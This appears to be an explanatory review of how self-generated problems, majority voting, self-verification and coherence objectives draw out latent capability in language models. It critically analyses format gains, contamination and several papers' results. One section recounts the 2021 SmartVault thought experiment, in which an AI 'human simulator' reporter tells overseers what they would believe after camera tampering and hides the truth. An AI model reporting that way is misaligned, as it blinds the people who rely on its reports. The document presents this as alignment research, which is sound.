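# Eliciting latent knowledge from language models through self-generated tasks

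## What latent knowledge is and how a model can set its own tasks

A language model is a program that continues text, and each answer it gives is only one sample of what it could have written. Researchers use *latent knowledge* and *latent capability* to mean what a model can be brought to do with little or no new information but does not show in its ordinary answers. *Elicitation* is any prompting or training meant to bring out such a capability rather than teach a new one. People usually write the questions and answers for elicitation, but since about 2022 researchers have also had the model write them. The model writes problems, attempts them and, in some designs, grades the attempts. Researchers then use the results as training data or as a test.

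### One question, from prompt to score

ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, includes this one: Anna runs 100 metres in 20 seconds. What is her average speed? There are four options, and the answer key gives B, 5 metres per second. In *Same Answer, New Box*, Lyu (2026) gave the question to Qwen2.5-7B, a model trained only to predict text. The prompt contained the question, the options and an instruction to reason step by step and finish with a single letter inside a box, a typesetting command for marking a final result. The model ended with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s."

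Because there are thousands of such outputs, a program called the *answer extractor* searches each one for the final answer, which is then compared with the key to decide the score. In this case the extractor looked only inside boxes and found none, so the correct answer was marked wrong. A second model, which other researchers had made by training Qwen2.5-7B further on mathematics, gave the same answer but ended its text with the letter B in a box, so it got the point.

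The first model did not put its answer in a box as the prompt asked, but a science test is not meant to measure whether a model follows layout instructions. Across 500 questions from this set, the second model's gain was 30.6 points with the box-only extractor, but only 9.8 points when Lyu reread the same outputs with an extractor that also accepts answers in running text.

### Training and prompting

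The two models differ by a stage of training. In the first stage, *pre-training*, the developer feeds the model an enormous body of text. The model assigns probabilities to the possible next word fragments, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters (the billions of numbers inside it) to make the fragment that came next more probable. The result is a *base model*. It has been trained on text containing many facts and methods, but that training did little to make it answer in the format a tester wants.

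The easiest way to steer a base model is *few-shot prompting*, which leaves its parameters unchanged. The user puts a few solved examples before the new question, and the model tends to continue the pattern by answering in the same manner.

*Fine-tuning* changes a model's parameters by continuing its training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, often questions with good answers. This makes the model more likely to produce answers of that kind.

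In *reinforcement learning with checkable answers*, the model writes several attempts at a problem, a program compares each with an answer key or runs it against tests, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. This requires no worked answers for the model to imitate. Most versions also penalize the model for drifting far from the *starting model*, which is the model before this stage of training.

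Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, argue that post-training elicits a capability if the model could already produce the behaviour within a practical number of attempts, and creates one otherwise. The training method doesn't determine which of these happens. Fine-tuning on solutions from a stronger model can teach a model behaviour it would never have produced, while reinforcement learning under a strong penalty may only make existing behaviour more frequent.

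### Four causes of a higher score

Suppose a model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly before an elicitation step and 70 after it. The 20-point increase is its *elicitation gain*, whatever the cause. At least four things could have caused it, and Anna's question can illustrate each.

The model may have had the ability all along and now use it more reliably. It used to reach 5 metres per second in some of its attempts and now does so in nearly all. Li and Liu show that when training maximises reward minus a penalty for leaving the base model, the ideal result is the base model's own distribution with each response's probability multiplied by exp(*R*/*β*) and then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. *R* is the reward and *β* is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the base model gives the right answer one time in twenty, and training rewards that answer with 1 and any other with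 0. If *β* is 0.2, the multiplier is about 148, and the right answer's share rises from 5 percent to about 89 percent. On a test that allows one attempt per question, this looks like a new skill. But an answer that starts with a probability of one in a billion remains very unlikely after the same multiplication.

A *format gain*, as in the box example, occurs when the model writes the same answer where the extractor will find it. Models tend to learn layout quickly. In *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) analyze a simplified task that has both a format and a substance. The loss drops quickly early in training as the model learns the format, and the slower improvement after that reflects ability. They recommend scoring only the part of the output that contains the answer.

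The model may also remember the test item. If Anna's question and its answer key were in the training data, which is called *contamination*, the model might answer B even to a version in which she takes 50 seconds and the right option is A. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) reports training the model Qwen3-8B on exact test questions. Accuracy on those questions rose from 55.4 to 99.2 percent. Accuracy also rose on questions held back from training, from 51.2 to 65.6 percent, so memorisation was not the only cause of improvement even in an experiment on deliberate memorisation.

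Such leaks occur in practice. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) documents base models that reproduce complete benchmark questions and reference answers when neither was in the input. But a leak does not always raise scores. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on an open model, compares matched training runs with and without the leaked material and finds substantial differences on some benchmarks and none on others. In one comparison, the cleaned data gave the better score. Another group of developers had attributed this effect to leaked copies whose layout differed from the test's.

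Lastly, the model may have learned something new, for instance that speed is distance divided by time. Arbitrary facts should be the clearest cases of new learning, because a model can't work them out by reasoning. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) describes fine-tuning a model on the code numbers that the Human Phenotype Ontology, a medical catalogue, assigns to clinical terms. Even for these codes, the model's latent knowledge predicted how fast it learned them. The paper tentatively suggests that fine-tuning often strengthened a weak association that was already there. So the line between eliciting knowledge and teaching it is blurred even for arbitrary facts.

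A before-and-after comparison alone cannot separate these causes, because any one or combination of them could raise a score from 50 to 70. The starting score does not help either. Donoway and colleagues point out that a latent ability and an absent one can look identical at first, and both can improve with more data. Their example is the question "What is 2 + 2?", to which "4", "a simple addition problem" and "2 × 2" are all correct replies. A model that can add but gives the wrong kind of reply may need only one example to see which kind the tester wants, whereas one example is not enough for a model that cannot add.

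They therefore propose to count information instead of accuracy. One adds up the model's loss on each training label at first sight, then subtracts the loss that the finished model would incur on the same number of fresh examples. In symbols, the excess description length is

EDL = Σ ℓ(θᵢ₋₁; xᵢ, yᵢ) − *n* · L_test(θ*),

where θᵢ₋₁ stands for the parameters just before example *i*, θ* for the final ones, ℓ for the loss on one example and *n* for the number of examples. The remainder estimates how much generalisable information the training put into the model. For random labels it comes to about zero, however long the training lasts. Cheaper checks exist for particular causes: a second extractor can expose a format gain, and changing the numbers in a question can expose a remembered answer.

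### The problem of 2021

The phrase "eliciting latent knowledge" had a narrower meaning and referred to a harder problem in the Alignment Research Center's December 2021 report, *Eliciting latent knowledge*. In it, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine a building called the SmartVault, which guards a diamond with machinery so complicated that an AI system has to operate it for the owner. One part of the system, the *predictor*, takes the camera's view and a proposed series of actions and predicts the video the camera would record. People watch the predicted video and judge whether the outcome is good.

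Some action sequences end with a fake diamond on the pedestal, or with a camera that no longer shows the room, but the video still looks fine. To predict that video correctly, the predictor must have taken the tampering into account, and in that sense it "knows" about the tampering.

A natural way to get at the predictor's latent knowledge is to train a second output, the *reporter*, which uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" Its training data would be scenes simple enough for people to label with confidence. Two different reporters would do perfectly on those scenes. A *direct translator* converts the predictor's internal information into human terms. A *human simulator* predicts what a person would believe after watching the video and gives that as the answer. In simple scenes the person is right, so both reporters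 have the same training loss and the data does not favour the direct translator. Shown a convincing fake, the human simulator answers yes. If the human labellers make mistakes, the human simulator fits the data better, because only it reproduces them.

Christiano and colleagues then looked for better data. One idea is to have the person who secretly planned the tampering supply the labels, so that they no longer match what an onlooker believes. But a reporter that reasons as well as possible *with human concepts* could match these labels too, and would still miss tampering that exploits physics no human understands. One plausible counterexample is enough to rule out a strategy under their rules, because they wanted a method that holds in the worst case. *ARC's first technical report*, from the Alignment Research Center, says the main difficulty is translation. An AI and a person may describe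 the same world in different concepts, and a training method has to find which of them correspond. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* gives a lay version in which someone asks a chatbot for a superintelligent insight, and it replies that his outgroup causes all problems, because that is what he is most likely to believe.

Improving benchmark accuracy is a much weaker result than solving this problem. A benchmark has an answer key because somebody already knows the answers. On Anna's question, a competent person's belief matches the truth, so a direct translator and a human simulator would both get full marks. A high score is evidence about questions that people can check, whereas the 2021 problem concerns questions beyond their ability to check.

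### The loop, on one arithmetic problem

A *self-generated task* is a problem that a model writes and then attempts, sometimes with an answer key or tests it also wrote. *Self-Questioning Language Models* (Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues, 2025) includes samples from a training run that used such tasks, and one sample is enough to show the steps.

The model first plays the *proposer*. It receives a request for a three-digit arithmetic problem and writes 563 + 247 − 189. The same model then plays the *solver* and attempts the problem several times, with some randomness so that the answers can differ. Suppose four attempts give 621, 621, 631 and 621. Nobody has supplied the correct answer, so the most frequent one, 621, becomes the *majority-vote label*. The three attempts that match it receive a reward of 1, and the other receives 0. A training update then makes attempts like the rewarded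 ones somewhat more likely, before the model writes the next problem. The proposer can also receive a reward, typically when the attempts partly agree. If they all agree, the problem was too easy, and if no two agree, there is no most frequent answer to use as the label.

The majority answer, 621, happens to be correct. A later problem from the same run was 384 ÷ (52 × 2) + 7³ − 111. The solver calculated 384 ÷ 104 as about 3.69, kept only the 3, and answered 235 instead of about 235.69. If most attempts drop the decimals this way, 235 becomes the label and training reinforces the error. Grading with a calculator instead of a vote would have rejected 235.

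How well the loop works therefore depends heavily on the grader. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, concludes that self-training works where answers can be checked, as in code and mathematics, and degrades where they can't. Some methods use only part of the loop. In Internal Coherence Maximization, the method presented in *Unsupervised Elicitation* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues), people write the questions and the model supplies only the labels. One can also skip the update and use the model's problems only as a test.

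### Early history, 2017 to 2022

The division into a proposer and a solver comes from work on agents that move and handle objects. *Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play* (Sukhbaatar, Lin and colleagues, 2017) set two versions of one agent, Alice and Bob, against each other. In one setting, a small grid world with a key, a door and a light, Alice changed a few things and stopped, and Bob had to undo her changes or, after a reset, repeat them. Bob lost reward for every step he took. Alice received γ · max(0, *t*_B − *t*_A), where *t*_B is Bob's time, *t*_A her own and γ a scaling constant. This rewarded her for slowing Bob down but penalized her own steps, so she did best by finding the simplest task that Bob could not yet do.

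*Asymmetric self-play for automatic goal discovery in robotic manipulation* (Plappert, Sampedro and colleagues at OpenAI, 2021) applied the game to a simulated robot arm. Alice moved objects on a table, the arrangement she left became Bob's goal, and she earned a reward if he failed to reach it. When Bob failed, he could learn from a recording of her movements. Every valid goal was achievable, because Alice had just achieved it. The analogy with language models is weakest here, because a language model can write a problem that has no answer or that it cannot solve.

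Training a model on its own filtered solutions has a separate origin in *STaR*, by Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022). They used a handful of worked examples to prompt GPT-J, a base model with six billion parameters, to write out its reasoning on every question in a dataset. They kept the reasoning that ended in the known correct answer, fine-tuned the original model on it, and used the improved model to write the reasoning for the next round. Where the model failed, they showed it the answer, asked for reasoning that led there, and removed the hint before training. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, the trained model scored 72.5 percent, compared with 73.0 percent for a fine-tuned model thirty times larger. On sums of up to five digits, accuracy reached 89.5 percent after 16 rounds, although few-shot prompting had solved fewer than one in a hundred two-digit sums. The two addition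 figures alone do not show whether this ability was latent or newly learned.

People still supplied the questions and the answer key for that work. In *Language Models Can Teach Themselves to Program Better* (Haluptzok, Bowers and Kalai, 2022), the model wrote its own programming puzzles and solutions for training. A Python interpreter ran the solutions and filtered out the incorrect ones, and fine-tuning on the rest more than doubled the model's accuracy on the test.

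## What theory says a model can learn from its own answers

The Python interpreter in that experiment could reject a solution even if the model had judged it correct, but a majority vote adds no outside information, because the model produced every answer being counted. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, point out that improvement under these conditions looks puzzling. The *data-processing inequality*, a standard result in information theory, implies that self-training cannot create information that the model does not already contain, yet scores often rise. The leading hypothesis, they write, is that models contain "hidden knowledge" that is hard to access. Self-training would then make that knowledge easier to access without adding any.

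### Information that a model can use

Shannon's conditional entropy, H(Y|X), measures how uncertain an answer Y remains for someone who has the problem X and unlimited time to compute. It is zero for a maths problem with exactly one right answer, such as 563 + 247 − 189, where only 621 is correct. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a study of how far further training can take a given model, concludes that whether training adds information about the answer may be the wrong question. The problem already determines the answer, but training can change the model's ability to compute it.

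Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, turned this distinction into a measure. They imagine a set of encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent. In Shannon's terms the messages reveal a great deal about the opponent's plans, since unlimited computation would decrypt them, but they are useless to an analyst who cannot break the cipher. Xu and colleagues therefore fix a family V of predictors, meaning the methods available to the person or program doing the predicting, and ask how much X helps the best of them:

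I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y|∅) − H_V(Y|X).

Here H_V(Y|∅) is the smallest average loss that any predictor in V reaches on Y without seeing X, and H_V(Y|X) is the smallest after seeing X. The difference is the *predictive V-information*, or usable information. Suppose the answer to a sum is equally likely to be any of eight numbers, so the smallest average loss without seeing the sum is three bits. If no predictor in V can add, seeing the sum leaves the loss at three bits, and the usable information is zero. If one of them can add, seeing the same sum reduces the loss to zero, and the usable information is three bits.

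The measure reduces to ordinary mutual information if V, the family of predictors, is unrestricted. Otherwise, computation such as decryption can increase it, so the data-processing inequality no longer holds. Mao and colleagues apply this to a model's internal representation of a question. Training may make the answer easier for a fixed family of predictors to predict from that representation while leaving its Shannon information roughly unchanged.

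A model cannot use its own answers to learn an arbitrary fact that was missing from its training data. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) invented a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari and a cure for it called Hoibalbali. Nothing in the question "What is the cure for Blue Striped Axzazari disease?" determines the answer, so no amount of computation on the question will produce the name. When the question X and the answer Y are independent, the usable information is zero for every choice of V. The name has to reach the model's parameters through training on text that contains it, and voting or longer reasoning cannot replace that training.

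### What a majority vote reinforces

Suppose a model attempts 100 maths questions that have no answer key, and on each question it gives the right answer in 40 percent of its attempts. On each of 70 questions, it also gives six different wrong answers, each in 10 percent of attempts. On each of the other 30, it gives the same wrong answer in the remaining 60 percent of attempts.

*TTRL* (2025), short for test-time reinforcement learning, trains a model by rewarding every attempt that matches its most common answer. When this model is trained that way, Li and Liu's idealised update, with the settings used earlier, multiplies the rewarded answer's probability by about 148 before rescaling. The right answer rises from 40 to 99 percent of attempts on the 70 questions, while the wrong answer rises from 60 to 99.6 percent on the other 30. If training continues to the limit, accuracy reaches 70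 percent, and the model gets the 30 questions wrong every time.

Anyone could have achieved nearly the same 30-point gain without training, by asking the untrained model each question many times and taking the most common answer, which is right on the 70 questions and wrong on the 30. Training lets the model give that answer in a single attempt. But before training, ten attempts at one of the 30 questions would include the right answer at least once 99.4 percent of the time, and at the limit of training they never do. The usual measure of this is *pass@k*, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct.

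Drawing more attempts per vote doesn't help. On one of the 30 questions, the right answer wins a vote of five attempts by luck about 32 percent of the time, but it wins a vote of 101 attempts only about 2 percent of the time. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) splits the error of a vote into two parts, one from the limited number of attempts and one from the model's true majority being wrong, and extra attempts reduce only the first.

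The example also assumes that the answer leading at the start always wins. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026) show in *The Race Is Decided Early!* that when two answers start close together, chance in the first few votes can determine the outcome. In their illustrative simulation with groups of eight attempts, the answer that began second won 30 percent of the runs. Once one answer has a clear lead, the reward widens it. They counted a question as decided when one answer reached 95 percent, and none of the 1,792 decided questions in the sets they kept training ever changed its winner. So a model can lose a right answer that was narrowly ahead, and separate training runs may settle on different answers.

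### When training on some questions repairs others

The 70 percent ceiling holds only if training on one question doesn't affect the model's answers to the others. In practice it can, because the model uses the same parameters for every question. Suppose the winning attempts on the 70 questions tend to write out every step, while those on the other 30 are wrong for unrelated reasons. Rewarding the winning attempts would make the model more likely to write out its steps on every question, which could correct its answers to some of the 30.

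Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, find evidence of this. They cite a TTRL run with Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. A vote over 64 attempts scored 66.4 percent before training and 85.2 percent after, and the trained model's average single attempt also beat the original vote. In their own run, they trained Qwen3-4B-Base on votes over one set of problems and tested it on the 134 hardest problems in MATH-500, nearly all of them absent from the training set. The base model's majority answer was wrong on 66 of these. After 20 training steps, the majority answer was correct on 13 of the 66, about three times as many as fresh sampling alone would correct.

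Their explanation is that, in a typical batch, a question's own votes account for less than 1 percent of the change in the model's output on that question, and the other questions account for the rest. A wrong label therefore does little harm unless many wrong labels push the parameters in the same direction. The combined effect of unrelated errors grows only with the square root of the number of questions, while the correct signal, which the questions share, eventually grows in proportion to that number.

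Wilson and colleagues tested this by corrupting correct rewards. When they flipped about 20 percent at random, the expected update kept its direction. When they flipped the same share by a rule, marking down the longest correct responses and marking up the shortest incorrect ones, the cosine between the corrupted and the correct update fell to 0.29, where 1 means the same direction. When they flipped 31 percent by this rule, the cosine was negative. A model can therefore exceed the ceiling when its correct answers share the same reasons and its errors have unrelated ones. If it got all 30 questions wrong because it drops decimals, the errors would reinforce one another.

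On all of MATH-500, training with voted labels raised the accuracy of a 64-attempt vote from 74.7 to 77.2 percent, but training with the true answers raised it to 84.5 percent. The votes may not account for all of the jump to 85.2 percent, because Qwen models improve even under rewards unrelated to correctness, as Wilson and colleagues acknowledge.

### When checking is easier than answering

A model can also grade itself by reading an answer and judging it. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, define what such a judgement is worth. Let J(f) be the average score of a generator f. A verifier g rates each of the generator's answers, and one then reweights the answers in favour of high ratings, for instance by discarding everything below a threshold. The *generation-verification gap* is the change in the average score:

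gap(f, g) = J(f reweighted by g) − J(f).

In self-improvement, f and g are the same model. Suppose the model is right in 40 of 100 attempts and, when verifying, accepts 80 percent of the right answers and 30 percent of the wrong ones. It keeps 32 right answers and 18 wrong ones, so accuracy rises from 40 percent to 64 percent among the kept answers, a gap of 24 points. If a verifier accepts right and wrong answers equally often, the gap is zero, however strict the verifier is.

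Training can turn this gap into a better model only if the generator's answers vary in quality, the ratings track correctness, and the training step reproduces the filtered answers faithfully. When these conditions hold, the new model improves by at least the gap minus whatever the training step loses.

Song and colleagues measured the gap in base models from several families. On grade-school word problems and competition maths, the smallest models solved some problems but had no gap with nearly every verification method. Checking a completed Sudoku grid is easier in principle than filling one in, but it still takes some ability. On four-by-four puzzles, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen-2 model had no gap, while the 72-billion-parameter version solved 8.8 percent and had a gap of 17 points.

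On trivia questions, the gap was below one point for every model, including one that answered 41 percent of them correctly. Song and colleagues suggest that a model either learned the fact or did not, so rechecking its answer adds little.

Davidson and colleagues have since found a gap between recognizing and recalling facts too, at an intermediate stage of learning. They fine-tuned eight open models on sentences that stated invented facts, and after each pass they asked each model to produce the answer and, separately, to tell it from a wrong one. Recognition came before recall in every family of models. A model could do neither when it had too little exposure to a fact, and could usually do both once it had enough. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash showed the same stages on real data as coverage improved, with stock prices furthest along, then basketball scores, then lottery numbers.

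The two findings are compatible because Davidson and colleagues supplied the candidate answers in their main tests, while Song and colleagues had each model judge its own. A model that would recognise "Hoibalbali" benefits from this only if the name appears among its attempts. Models can also accept too many answers. After training on a changed fact, Davidson and colleagues' models produced the new answer but accepted both the new and the old one as correct.

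Repeating the cycle of answering, filtering and training soon stopped helping. When Song and colleagues tested Qwen-1.5 models on the word problems, the gap shrank almost to nothing within two or three rounds, whatever the model's size. Pass@k rose for small k and fell for large k, as it does over the full 100 questions in the voting example. After the first round, two of the models had improved by more than the gap could account for. Song and colleagues attribute the excess to better formatting, because a strict answer extractor and a more flexible one gave different scores before that round and matching scores after it.

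### Sharpening

Huang and colleagues describe voting, self-judging and similar methods as forms of *sharpening*, which is any process that shifts a model towards the responses it is most certain of, as measured by a *self-reward* computed from the base model alone. Their proofs use the simplest self-reward, the log-probability that the base model assigns to a whole response. This is easy to compute for any given response, but finding the most likely response is NP-hard in the worst case, meaning that no known method does it efficiently for every model. They propose this difference in difficulty as a place where hidden knowledge could lie.

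Let y*(x) be the most likely response to a prompt x. A model is (ε, δ)-sharpened if it gives y*(x) with probability at least 1 − δ on all but a fraction ε of prompts. A δ below one half is enough for practical purposes, because choosing the most likely next token at each step is then guaranteed to produce y*(x) on those prompts, provided there is only one most likely response.

How hard this is depends on *coverage*, that is, on how often the base model already produces y*(x). Huang and colleagues define a coefficient

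C_cov = E[1/π_base(y*(x)|x)],

the average over prompts of one divided by that probability. If the best response has probability 1/10 on half the prompts and 1/1,000 on the rest, the coefficient is 505, and the hard prompts account for nearly all of it. Any method that works only by sampling the base model and reading off probabilities needs, in the worst case, a number of samples that grows roughly in proportion to C_cov. Sampling many responses per prompt and fine-tuning on the likeliest comes close to this limit.

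Reinforcement learning doesn't need good coverage if it explores responses the base model rarely gives. But its standard form needs a *margin*, meaning that the most likely response must be more probable than every other by some fixed factor. The ideal result of this training is the base model's probabilities raised to the power 1 + 1/β and rescaled to sum to 1. With β at 0.5 the power is 3, so a 60–40 split between two responses becomes 77–23, but a 51–49 split becomes only 53–47.

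None of these definitions depends on correctness, so a model that gives the common wrong answer to all 30 questions is perfectly sharpened on them. Huang and colleagues use the term *sharpening mechanism* for the empirical claim that certainty goes with quality. In their tests of seven models on six tasks, choosing the most probable of 50 sampled responses often beat the usual step-by-step decoding. The most probable response can still differ from the majority answer, because many different derivations may lead to 621 without any one of them being the most probable text.

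He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, extend the argument to reinforcement learning with rewards that come from the model itself, whether from votes, confidence or low entropy. They show that training on any of these rewards converges towards sharpening the model's initial distribution, which works if the model's initial confidence matches correctness and fails badly otherwise. Wilson and colleagues object that this treats each question by itself, which makes the 13 repaired majorities hard to explain.

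### Coherence across questions

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, make the relations between questions the centre of their theory. They score a whole set of answers by how well the answers predict one another. Put the questions in any order, take the log-probability that the model gives to the first answer, add the log-probability of the second answer given the first, and continue:

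χ = Σ log₂ P(aₙ | a₁, …, aₙ₋₁).

This is the *coherence* of the set. It is never above zero, and values closer to zero mean a better fit. If the probabilities obey the chain rule, the order of the examples makes no difference. This is only approximately true for real language models, because their outputs depend on that order.

In their example, 30 percent of people put mayonnaise on both burgers and fries, and nobody puts it on only one. The other 70 percent split evenly between mustard and something else for burgers and, independently, between ketchup and something else for fries, so each of these options gets 35 percent. Mayonnaise is the least popular choice for each food, but mayonnaise on both is the most likely combination, at 30 percent against 17.5 percent for mustard with ketchup. Its coherence is also higher, at −1.74 against −2.51. Choosing the most probable answer to each question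 separately would miss this combination.

Searching all combinations is infeasible for more than a few questions, so Qiu and colleagues use *Gibbs sampling*, which repeatedly picks a question at random and draws a new answer to it given the current answers to all the others. A debate in which two copies of a model keep revising their arguments in reply to each other is exactly Gibbs sampling with two questions. Bootstrapping, where each answer joins the examples for the next, approximates it. Internal Coherence Maximization, the method of Wen and colleagues, maximises a close variant of the same objective.

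The link to accuracy runs through *regularisation*, the practice of penalising complicated hypotheses so that a learner does not fit the quirks of a few examples. Reversing the sign of coherence gives the number of bits it takes to write down the answers in a code built from the model's probabilities. Answers that follow one rule the model finds natural need few bits, and a collection of unrelated exceptions needs many. Qiu and colleagues prove that, for N labelled questions and with probability 1 − δ, accuracy on those questions differs from accuracy on the full set by at most

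√((−2χ + log₂ e + log₂(1/δ)) / 2N).

With 1,000 labels and δ = 0.05, this allows a difference of up to 15 points for answers that take 20 bits and up to 32 points for answers that take 100 bits.

The length of the code depends on which model supplies the probabilities. Qiu and colleagues call this model the *prior*, and their Theorem 5.5 is about choosing it. The theorem applies to a learner that picks the answers with the highest accuracy on the labelled questions minus a penalty for code length. It gives a lower bound on the accuracy of the result and shows that this bound is highest when the prior is as close as possible to the distribution that generated the true answers, as measured by KL divergence, a standard way to compare two probability distributions. The claim that a pre-trained language model is the closest prior available is a practical judgement based on how much text the model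 has seen, and the theorem does not prove it.

The guarantee also applies only in an extreme regime, where log₂(1/δ) is much larger than the length of the answers in bits. If the answers take 100 bits and log₂(1/δ) is 1,000, one term of the bound subtracts √(2,000/N) from the guaranteed accuracy, and keeping that loss below 10 percentage points takes more than 200,000 labelled questions. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that raising a lower bound does not make a method the best one, that a method that wins in the worst case may lose on typical problems, and that they have not compared coherence with other regularisers.

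The theorem also assumes labels, whereas self-training usually maximises coherence alone. Conjecture 5.9 would connect the two. Its premise is that the prior has already absorbed the labelled examples from its own training, so answers that fit the prior tend to fit those examples too. According to the conjecture, the two procedures become equivalent for large sets if there are roughly as many unlabelled questions as comparable labelled examples that the prior has effectively learned from. With far more questions, coherence among the new answers could outweigh what the prior learned.

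Qiu and colleagues support this with a heuristic argument. It relies on the unproved approximations that total training loss is roughly linear in accuracy times the number of examples, and that averages over questions stabilize as the set grows. So they have proved that coherence helps a learner that has labels, but not that it can replace the labels.

What the model learns then depends on the prior. A conspiracy theory can be coherent, but Qiu and colleagues reply that most such theories conflict with the bulk of pre-training text and so score poorly. They leave open whether the prior always picks out the truth. It seems least likely to do so where much of the text shares the same error. The human simulator in the SmartVault problem could also score well, since people's mistaken beliefs about the vault may be fully consistent with one another.

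The paper's own test of coherence as a training signal is small. It used 40 rounds of Gibbs sampling with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a one-billion-parameter model, on sets of 100 grade-school word problems, changing only the examples in the prompt. Accuracy rose from 24.9 to 35.6 percent on average. The best round of each run averaged 45.9 percent, but identifying that round requires an answer key. On held-out questions, accuracy rose from roughly 30 to 40 percent. Meta, the model's developer, reports 44.4 percent for the same model on this benchmark. The prompts differ, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but a better prompt might have produced much of the gain without the sampling.

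## Experiments in which the model writes its own problems

Qiu and colleagues took their word problems from an existing collection, while Chen and colleagues had the model write its own. For each run, Chen and colleagues supplied only a single prompt that names a topic. The arithmetic prompt asks for a three-digit problem with unpredictable numbers, and their run produced 563 + 247 − 189. The algebra prompt asks for three varied word problems about linear equations, and the program keeps the last one. The coding prompt asks for a problem like the easy exercises on LeetCode, a practice site for programmers, together with five test cases.

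Reinforcement learning updates the model as a solver throughout the run and as a proposer every five steps.

### Rewards without an answer key

The solver makes *N* = 4 attempts at each problem. Let y_maj be the most common answer and *m* the number of attempts that give it. In the arithmetic and algebra runs the rewards are

R_solver(yᵢ) = 1 if yᵢ = y_maj, and 0 otherwise;

R_proposer(x) = 1 if 1 < *m* < *N*, and 0 otherwise.

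With four attempts, the proposer receives its reward when two or three of them agree. (The paper's general formula has 0 < *m* in place of 1 < *m*, which would also reward problems on which all four attempts differ.)

Neither reward depends on the right answer. Attempts at a problem can produce different answers because the problem is moderately hard or because it is ambiguous, and the proposer receives the same reward either way. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the method has no safeguard against unreasonable questions.

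For code, the solver's reward is the share of the five tests that its program passes, and the proposer receives 1 if that share is neither zero nor one. Checking a program against tests is often easier than writing it, so the experiment uses tests here instead of the vote. A computer runs the tests, but the model wrote the expected outputs. If one of the five is wrong, a correct program scores 0.8, a program that repeats the mistake scores 1, and the proposer can receive its full reward because of the faulty test.

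The problems became harder during training. The first sample coding problem is to square every number in a list, and the sample from step 20 is to find the longest stretch without repeated elements in a list.

### Results and the format-only control

The test problems came from sources other than the model. A program generated the multiplication problems, the linear equations came from a benchmark called OMEGA, and the coding problems came from Codeforces, a site for programming contests. The scores after training are averages over three runs.

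| Test and model | Questions | Before | After self-play | After format-only training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-digit multiplication, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 4,096 | 0.791 | 0.948 | 0.826 |
| Linear equations, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 100 | 0.440 | 0.600 | 0.553 |
| Codeforces, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B-Instruct | 123 | 0.320 | 0.391 | not run |
| Codeforces, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 123 | 0.211 | 0.243 | not run |
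| Codeforces, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 123 | 0.22–0.23 | 0.382 | not run |

On Codeforces, the Qwen model solved about nine more problems, the smaller Llama model about four more, and the larger Llama model about 19 more. The larger Llama model's result matters because Qwen models tend to improve even under rewards unrelated to correctness, so a gain in another family is harder to dismiss.

The last column shows the control for format gains. The arithmetic and algebra tasks require the model to put its final number in a set format, so some of the gain could come from learning that format. Chen and colleagues therefore repeated these runs with a *format-only reward*, which gave the solver 1 for a correctly formatted answer and 0 otherwise, whatever the number was. This reward recovered 0.035 of the 0.157 gain on multiplication (22 percent) and 0.113 of the 0.160 gain on linear equations (71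 percent). The remaining gain on linear equations is 4.7 percentage points, or about five more correct answers per 100 questions.

The paper concludes that self-play produced "genuine gains in reasoning ability". The multiplication results support this, at least in that learning the format cannot explain most of the improvement. The three format-only runs varied a lot, with a standard deviation of 0.079, but given their average and spread, none can have scored above 0.94, which is below the self-play average.

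The case for linear equations is much weaker. A score near 0.6 on 100 questions has a sampling error of about 0.05, which is as large as the difference in dispute. There is no control for code, and the stated reason is that a program is long text with no set place for an answer. But a program can also fail on layout, for example by returning a value when the test expects printed output.

### Best steps, edited prompts and a frozen proposer

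Each score after training is the best test accuracy that a run reached in 100 steps, which tends to overstate the model's true accuracy. If a model's true accuracy never changed but its measured score fluctuated with a standard deviation of two points, the best of 100 independent measurements would be about five points too high. The real inflation is probably smaller, because neighbouring training steps are far from independent. The format-only runs were scored the same way and the starting model was not, so the format-only runs are a fairer comparison for self-play.

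Chen and colleagues also edited the prompts by hand until the model produced usable problems in a readable form, and they name this as a possible source of bias. The description "one prompt" therefore understates how much people contributed, especially since the topics match the tests.

The results in the table come from updating the proposer every five steps. With a proposer that was never updated, multiplication still reached 0.934, which is 91 percent of the gain, so a curriculum that adapts to the solver seems to add little on multiplication. Writing 6,400 problems before training, sixteen per request, gave less varied problems and worse learning. The researchers suggest that the model needs the adaptive notion of difficulty that self-play supplies, but the frozen proposer lacked this too and did nearly as well as the updated one. Asking for sixteen problems at once may be the more likely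 cause.

The same comparison weakens the algebra result. The score on linear equations was 0.556 when the proposer was updated at every step, 0.546 when it was updated every ten steps and 0.563 when it was never updated, all about the same as with format-only training. Only updating every five steps did clearly better, and the researchers preferred that setting after seeing these test scores.

Multiplication is therefore the only clear gain beyond format. The starting model already solved 79 percent of these problems, so it evidently had a method but used it unreliably. Self-play may simply have made its use of that method more reliable. The paper doesn't report majority-vote results for the starting model, which would help settle this by showing how many errors voting could already correct without self-play.

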